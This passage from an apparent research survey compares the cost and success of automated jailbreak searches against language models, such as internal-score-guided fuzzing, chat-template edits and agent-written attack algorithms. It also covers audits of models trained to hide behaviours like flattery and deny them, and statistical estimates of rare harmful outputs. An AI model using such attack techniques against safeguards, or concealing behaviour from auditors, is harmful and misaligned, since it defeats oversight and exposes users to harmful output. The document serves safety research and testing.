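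On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR took about 2.4 seconds per response, so a failed search took about 216 seconds. It solved 43% of the requests. Counting the failed searches, each discovery took about 331 seconds, compared with the 45 reported. For NeuronFuzz, the figure rises only from 73 seconds to 76. The next table gives the resulting break-even points, in discoveries.

| Model | Setup | LLM-Fuzzer, successes only | LLM-Fuzzer, with failures | PAIR, successes only | PAIR, with failures |
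|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 1,018 s | 21 | 14 | Never | Never |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,358 s | 31 | 31 | Never | Never |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,033 s | 22 | 20 | 1,476 | 17 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 879 s | 13 | 3 | 400 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,270 s | 21 | 5 | Never | 5 |

A tester would do better without the internal score on the two models where PAIR solved nearly everything. On the two where ordinary jailbreak prompts hardly ever work, using the score saves as much effort as it takes within about five discoveries. Böhme and Paul's second result suggests this pattern, since analysis that takes a lot of effort is most useful when failures are rare. The exact numbers depend on my estimate of F, and they would favour PAIR more if the tester abandoned hopeless PAIR searches early.

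The setup times also exclude collecting the 14,000 labelled prompts that the score learns from and checking that the score ranks successful jailbreaks ahead of failed ones. That check used 4,000 generated and judged responses per model. At LLM-Fuzzer's pace on Llama, about 0.46 seconds per response, it would add half an hour and move the break-even point against LLM-Fuzzer from 22 discoveries to about 61. A developer who tests a new snapshot every week may have to repeat much of this work each time, unless the old score still works on the new weights.

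### Responses, seconds and operations

Counting responses and measuring running time can rank the same methods in opposite orders. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG generated one response per discovery and LLM-Fuzzer generated 215, yet GCG took more than six times as long. GCG can evaluate up to 256,000 candidate strings per request without generating a response to any of them, and the response count excludes this work. NeuronFuzz also generated one response per discovery, but scored only about 160 candidates first.

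Measuring time per round can also make a method look faster than it is overall. Mechanistic AutoDAN greatly reduced the time per round but only slightly reduced the total time, because it still had to generate and judge responses.

Judging responses can itself take a lot of time. Shen and colleagues' judge model took 1,425 seconds to judge 520 responses, or 2.7 seconds each, while a set of text rules judged them all in under a second. It is unclear how much accuracy the rules sacrifice, because the paper's accuracy figures for both methods are inconsistent with the error rates printed beside them.

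Counting arithmetic operations is a better way to compare algorithms than measuring running time, which depends on the hardware and on how many prompts it processes at once. But the count leaves out API charges and the time people spend settling disagreements between judges. The best measure is usually whichever resource the tester is short of. A developer with its own weights will often be short of processor time. An outside tester of a closed model is more likely to be short of queries, since providers limit how fast queries can be sent and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests.

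### Rivals that rely on responses

A search can get good feedback without using the model's activations. TemplateFuzz changes a model's chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins, and learns from judged responses which kinds of change work. Across twelve open-weight models, the best template it found for each model succeeded on an average of 90.5% of 520 harmful requests. On Llama-2-7B, random changes already reached 74.0%, and response feedback raised this to 95.6%.

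Anyone who runs an open-weight model can edit its template, but most people who use a model through an app or an API can't. Shen and colleagues also imitated altered templates inside ordinary prompts to five commercial models. Any one of the five best versions was enough for 80% to 100% of a sample of requests. Their experiments did not include GPT-OSS-20B or Gemma-4-E4B, the models on which NeuronFuzz had its largest lead, so they don't show whether response feedback would have been enough for those two models.

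*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents TriageFuzz, a method designed to use as few queries as possible. On Gemma-7B it reached a 90% success rate with a budget of 18 queries per request, while the best competing method needed 62. With 25 queries it succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4o and 80.5% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 61.5% and 28% for the best alternative. Both are older models, from 2024.

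Chen and colleagues call TriageFuzz a black-box method, and it doesn't read the target's internals, but it does read those of a second, open-weight model. It uses one of that model's attention heads to estimate which words are likely to trigger a refusal, and a probe to decide which candidates to develop further. This works because models largely refuse the same prompts. The rank correlation of the probes' scores was high between most pairs of models, often close to 0.9, and swapping the second model for another usually changed the success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

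The savings in queries are therefore evidence for internal guidance. A tester can also spread the setup time across many targets by building the score once on an open model. If the setup takes 1,000 seconds and the tester has ten models to examine, guidance needs to save only 100 seconds per model to make up for it. The query budget leaves out the work done on the second model, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as extra local computation. That omission is reasonable for someone who pays per query, but it would be a serious gap in a comparison of total compute.

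### Better search algorithms

Another way to reduce the compute needed per discovery is to keep the signal that guides the search and improve the search algorithm. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents write new attack algorithms, test them under a fixed compute budget and use the results to write better ones. These algorithms are white-box methods because they need gradients, but like GCG, they use the probability of a chosen output to guide the search, not a score read from activations.

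One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published methods and ran 100 experiments. On 40 harmful requests the agent had not seen, its best algorithm got the model to misclassify 80%, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. An independent run produced a quite different algorithm that reached 75%. Algorithms the agent had developed on three unrelated models also succeeded in all 50 tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist instructions hidden in its input. The best earlier method, with its settings tuned automatically, succeeded in 82%.

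Setup used little computation on the safeguard model. Each development experiment had a budget of 10¹⁵ operations, so 100 of them used up to 10¹⁷, and a single attack in the final evaluation could use three times that. These figures leave out the agent's own computation, which may well have been larger.

These results weaken some comparisons that favour internal scores. GCG dates from 2023, and beating it doesn't show that output probabilities are a poor signal, because a better algorithm might get much more out of them. *Claudini* doesn't test whether its algorithms would match NeuronFuzz, and making a classifier return the wrong label is a different task from getting a chatbot to give harmful help. *Claudini*'s agents could also work on activation-guided searches, which might improve by as much.

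### Auditors with and without internal tools

The most direct comparison of testers with and without access to internals comes from alignment auditing, in which an investigator looks for an unknown bad behaviour in a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, and to deny it when asked. They taught each behaviour in two ways and its denial in two ways, which gave 56 models.

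The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 setups and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a judge model decided whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each setup 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per setup.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools used another language model to write many varied inputs, ran them all and returned the results. They needed no activations, but they did need more control over the input format than a chat window gives. One, which had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%, and the other two reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write such inputs itself, the same techniques gave no improvement over chat.

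The five internal tools included sparse autoencoder features, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. Their value depended on how the researchers trained the model under test. On models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training to deny it, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. After the stronger training to deny the behaviour, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty was harmful overall, with a success rate of 22.3%, partly because steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued.

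Under the cost model, a successful audit takes an average of 2.8 runs with chat alone and 1.7 with the best tool, so that tool would be worth using even if it raised the cost of each run by up to 63%. On the models where the internal tools helped, they would be worth using only if they raised the cost per run by at most 17%. Where they lowered the success rate, they would not be worth using even if they added no cost.

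Internals clearly helped in some cases, though the averages obscure this. On one document-trained model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features and 14 with activation oracles. It did slightly better with two of the tools that wrote varied inputs, identifying the behaviour in 15 runs with each, and those tools didn't need internals.

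The comparison may be unfair to internal tools. Three of the five read activations only on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, while the agent could tell the input-writing tools what to look for. The limit of 25,000 tokens also excluded the tools' own output, so the extra language model's work did not count toward it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often had good evidence and failed to use it. For example, the agent saw features about the format of programming problems but asked general questions about coding, and missed that the model was writing solutions that only passed the tests. A stronger agent might get more out of the same tools.

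Internals have been more useful in other audits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise in which auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from their responses alone. In another study they cite, an agent that compared activations from before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data significantly better than agents that could only ask questions. That method requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

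### Lessons from evaluations of fuzzers

Software researchers have found it hard to show that one fuzzer is better than another. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined the experiments in 32 papers and found problems in every one. Its own tests showed that such problems can lead to wrong conclusions. *SoK* (2024) reviewed 150 papers and found that many still disregarded the established guidelines on statistical tests. It also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers and could not fully do so.

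Comparisons of red-teaming methods are open to the same mistakes, including unequal budgets. In the NeuronFuzz experiments, a failed search on GPT-OSS-20B probably lasted about 220 seconds with either PAIR or LLM-Fuzzer, while NeuronFuzz needed 73 seconds per request, or 85 with its setup time spread over the 100 requests. This difference favoured the rivals, which makes NeuronFuzz's lead on that model more convincing. *Claudini* avoids the problem by giving every algorithm the same number of operations.

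Fuzzers also make random choices, so a single run can mislead. On Llama-3.1-8B, NeuronFuzz solved 100 requests and LLM-Fuzzer 97, a gap that could easily disappear or reverse in a second run. The gap on GPT-OSS-20B, 96 to 48, is large enough that this is unlikely. Repeated runs matter most for small differences, and for methods that build on their own early discoveries, where one lucky find can shape the rest of the search.

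A benchmark should count failures, because the quantity that guides a search is a poor way to score it. Fuzzers that reach more code don't necessarily find more bugs, and neuron coverage is an even weaker guide. *Claudini* gives an example using the loss, which is lower when the desired output is more probable. The researchers measured the loss on the one request they used for development and on 40 new ones.

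| Algorithm | Loss in development | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO (published) | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG (published) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC (published) | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent's second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Agent's first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |

The algorithm with the lowest loss in development had the lowest success rate. On new requests, ranking the algorithms by loss gave the same order as ranking them by success rate. An internal score needs the same check on requests that were not used to build or tune it.

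Because every model in AuditBench has a known, planted flaw, researchers can also count the flaws a tester misses, which they can't do with real ones. But the way researchers plant a flaw affects which tools can find it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. If Sheshadri and colleagues had built only the easiest type, they would have concluded that internal tools help.

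## What a search that finds nothing says about remaining failures

Program testers use coverage to decide when to stop as well as which inputs to try. They continue while their tests reach new branches and consider stopping when the number of branches reached levels off. A red team could use concept coverage in the same way, though only for the concepts on its list. A tester also needs to estimate how many failures may remain, most simply by random sampling.

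### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from last month's user traffic, generates one response to each and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. If users send a million such prompts a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day, and lowering the bound to one a day would take three million trials without a failure. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a sample this small can't be used to distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because it would almost always contain no failures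 at either rate.

The bound applies only to the distribution the prompts came from, and only if the trials are independent. A guided search breaks both conditions. It moves towards prompts that ordinary users would rarely send, and each candidate depends on earlier ones, so 10,000 descendants of one starting prompt may all test the same weakness. It's also unclear what n should be. NeuronFuzz, for example, scores many candidates per request but judges only one response.

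A tester can still use the formula by treating each complete search as one trial. If the search fails on each of 100 randomly drawn requests, it would probably succeed on at most 3% of similar requests. The bound does not apply to a better search, such as one that uses the attack algorithms AI agents wrote in *Claudini*.

A failed search is also more reassuring the more often the search finds flaws that exist. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a certain flaw. If the search finds such flaws 90% of the time when they are present, a failed search lowers that chance to 9%. If it finds them 22% of the time, as AuditBench's agent did on its hardest type of model, the chance falls only to 44%. Researchers can measure these detection rates only on flaws they have planted, and real flaws may be harder to find.

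### Counting behaviours seen only once

A tester who has covered 60% of a program's branches doesn't know whether the other 40% would take another week to reach or can't be reached at all. Ecologists sampling insects in a rainforest have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the statistical methods they use for this to fuzzing, treating each test as an insect and each behaviour, such as a path through the program, as a species.

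The central quantity is the probability that the next test will show a behaviour that no earlier test has shown. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

U(n) ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of behaviours that exactly one of the n tests has shown. With 5 such behaviours in 10,000 tests, the estimate is 0.0005, or one new behaviour in every 2,000 tests. To see why this works, pick any of the 10,000 tests and imagine that it had come last. It would have shown something new only if no other test had shown the same behaviour, and that is true of 5 tests in 10,000.

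If failures count as behaviours and no test has failed yet, the first failure would be a new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error. The estimate is looser here than 3/n, which gives 0.0003, and unlike 3/n it drops to zero if every behaviour has appeared at least twice. Its advantage is that it shows whether the search is still finding new behaviours. Böhme also extrapolates the estimate, so a client who wants the chance of a new discovery below 10⁻⁸ can find out roughly how many more tests that would take.

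For a neural network, the estimated chance that the next test shows a new behaviour depends on what the tester counts as a behaviour. Of the 4,999 top-1 patterns that Ma and colleagues got from 5,000 photographs, 4,998 appeared once, so the estimated chance that the next photograph gives a new pattern is 99.96%. With neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, one image can activate every unit, so the chance of activating a new one can be zero after a single test, but neither figure measures how many failures remain.

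Counting kinds of failure makes more sense. If a red team finds 40 failures in 10,000 random tests, and six kinds of failure appear only once, about six of the next 10,000 tests should reveal a new kind. This estimate still relies on the judge, and on categories fine enough to separate one weakness from another.

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next test comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its distribution whenever it finds something. Suppose a program rejects 9,999 inputs in the same way and accepts the 10,000th, which reaches a large unexplored part of the code. Only one behaviour has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 0.0001. But the fuzzer will now mutate the accepted input, and many of the mutants will reach new code, so the estimate is far too low just before the fuzzer makes most of its discoveries.

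Böhme tested the estimate on six programs, running AFL for a total of 8.2 months, and found a reasonably low bias that shrank as the campaigns went on. The bias could well be larger for a prompt search that follows an internal score, because such a search concentrates on a narrower set of candidates as it proceeds.

### The exponential cost of further bugs

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk found that a tester with twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding each additional bug in the original time may require doubling the machines again. They used data from almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time.

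The likely reason is that the remaining bugs are progressively rarer. If one bug turns up in 1,000 tests, the next in 2,000 and the one after that in 4,000, finding ten more in the same time takes about a thousand times as many machines. A tester should therefore expect to find little or nothing in the week after a productive one, even if many rare failures remain. Users will keep sampling the model long after the red team stops, usually on a far larger scale.

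The finding concerns running the same fuzzer on more machines. Better guidance can make a rare failure easy to reach, which is the main argument for using a model's internals.

### Making rare failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling can estimate failure rates far below 1/n. The tester samples from an altered distribution q, in which failures are more common than in the original distribution p, and gives each failure a weight of p/q:

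estimate = (1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the samples xᵢ that fail

If failures occur once in a million samples and sampling from q makes each one 100,000 times as likely, about 100 of 1,000 samples will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton observe that testers can turn any red-teaming method into an estimator of this kind if they can compute the weights.

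Their experiments are now dated and used tiny models, with one to four layers. They drew random prompts from eight simple distributions and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which this happened on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion prompts, as measured on 4.3 billion prompts, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

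Wu and Hilton tried two versions of importance sampling. One used gradients to favour tokens that make the target output more likely, treating each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, with moves adapted from the GCG attack, and could exploit combinations of tokens. Both need the exact probability of each prompt under the original distribution, and fail if the search can't find prompts that trigger the output.

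Activation extrapolation needs no triggering prompt. The main version records the final activation vector for each of n ordinary prompts and splits it into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and the other the remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder to make n² artificial vectors, and counts how many would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

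Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because a failure can be too hard to find and still have a rate that a tester can estimate. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, nobody can feasibly find a prompt that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

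Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found a less clear ranking. Wu and Hilton had used a scoring rule that can't handle an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to overestimate.

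Parulekar and Liu added a method that samples activations instead of prompts and works through intermediate levels, much as one could treat a one-in-a-million event as six successive one-in-ten steps. Its estimates were less biased than extrapolation's but varied more, and extrapolation did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates. A safety team may prefer overestimates, since a mistaken estimate of zero looks like good news. Both methods can count activations that no prompt produces, so some of the failures they include may be unreachable.

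### Sampling the same prompt again

A model that samples its tokens can also refuse a prompt many times and then answer it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open-weight models. They compared one response, made by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 randomly sampled ones. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

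| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, but a single refusal is clearly poor evidence that a request is safe.

To avoid generating so many responses, Angell and colleagues steered each model away from refusing and used the steered model as the altered distribution. The main objection to steering is that there may be no prompt that produces the steered state. This method avoids that objection because a steered response is ordinary text to which the unmodified model also assigns some probability, and the weight p/q accounts for that probability. The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities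 of about one in 10,000.

An estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to other wordings. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the most harmful of 25 harmless-looking paraphrases. Some published estimates are also as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too low for a check with 10,000 samples to confirm.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. They mostly estimated the chance that a given token would appear in a response, because they could check those estimates independently, down to 10⁻⁹, using the original model's token probabilities. For 50-token responses from GPT-2 small and events rarer than one in ten million, their method needed about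 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. Even counting the training, their method used about 950 times less compute.

The saving was much smaller when the event required three words in a set order. It reached 35-fold for the rarest such event, but for more common ones, training took more compute than it saved. Harmful responses are more complicated than either kind of event, and nobody has reference probabilities for them at such low rates.

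Importance sampling can also go wrong unnoticed. Suppose a model fails in one way with probability 1 in a million and in another with probability 9 in a million, and the altered model makes only the rarer kind common. The tester sees plenty of failures with steady weights and estimates a failure rate of 1 in a million, when the true total is 10 in a million. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a tester can't tell from the observed weights whether the sampling missed other failures. A guided search has the same weakness, since it finds the kinds of failure it is guided towards.

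### Calculating a rate without running the model

Some probabilities can be calculated from a network's structure without sampling. For example, if a unit computes x₁ − x₂ from two independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution, the result has a variance of 2 and exceeds 6 about once in 90,000 cases.

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since built its research around this idea. In 2025 it adopted the goal of outperforming random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* describes. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the conjecture behind this goal, which is that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well.

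The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* passes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer. This was significantly more accurate than sampling for wide networks with random weights, and the paper also demonstrates it on rare outputs. Training gives weights a structure that random ones lack, so the result doesn't yet apply to language models.

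The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a longer-term plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. Such training could instead teach the model to fail in ways the estimate misses, so the plan calls for an estimator that stays accurate as the model is trained against it.

### Forecasts from output probabilities

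In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted rare failures without reading activations. They measured the probability of the unwanted output for each test prompt. This probability is informative even when the output never appears. They then examined how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

If Q(n) is the probability exceeded by only one prompt in n, −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For instance, if Q is 10⁻⁶ for n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ for n = 1,000, −log₁₀ Q has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about one in 460, for 10,000 prompts and about one in 60 for 100,000. The researchers fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test set.

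When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 on Claude models from 2024, 86% of forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of comparisons, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful response takes many samples.

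Estimates based on internals can fill that gap. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to reliably predict the worst cases among the rest. The two approaches are complementary because internals help to estimate the risk of each prompt, and the forecast extends those estimates to untested prompts. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same task.

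Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and they did not test attackers who adapt to the model. They also warn that optimised searches can find failures too rare to occur in ordinary use, or miss common ones because they attack in the wrong way.

### When someone chooses the input

All these rates are averages over a stated distribution or extrapolations from one, and an attacker doesn't draw prompts from that distribution. On GPT-OSS-20B, ordinary jailbreak attempts hardly ever succeeded, yet NeuronFuzz found a working prompt for nearly every request. A model with a hidden trigger can have a failure rate of almost zero on normal traffic and still fail every time someone types the trigger.

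Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, so if all are equally likely, a single failing prompt adds only 10⁻⁹⁴ to the failure rate. To rule out even one, a tester would have to prove that the failure rate is below that figure, which amounts to proving that no failing prompt exists. Verifiers can produce such proofs only for much smaller networks and simpler properties.
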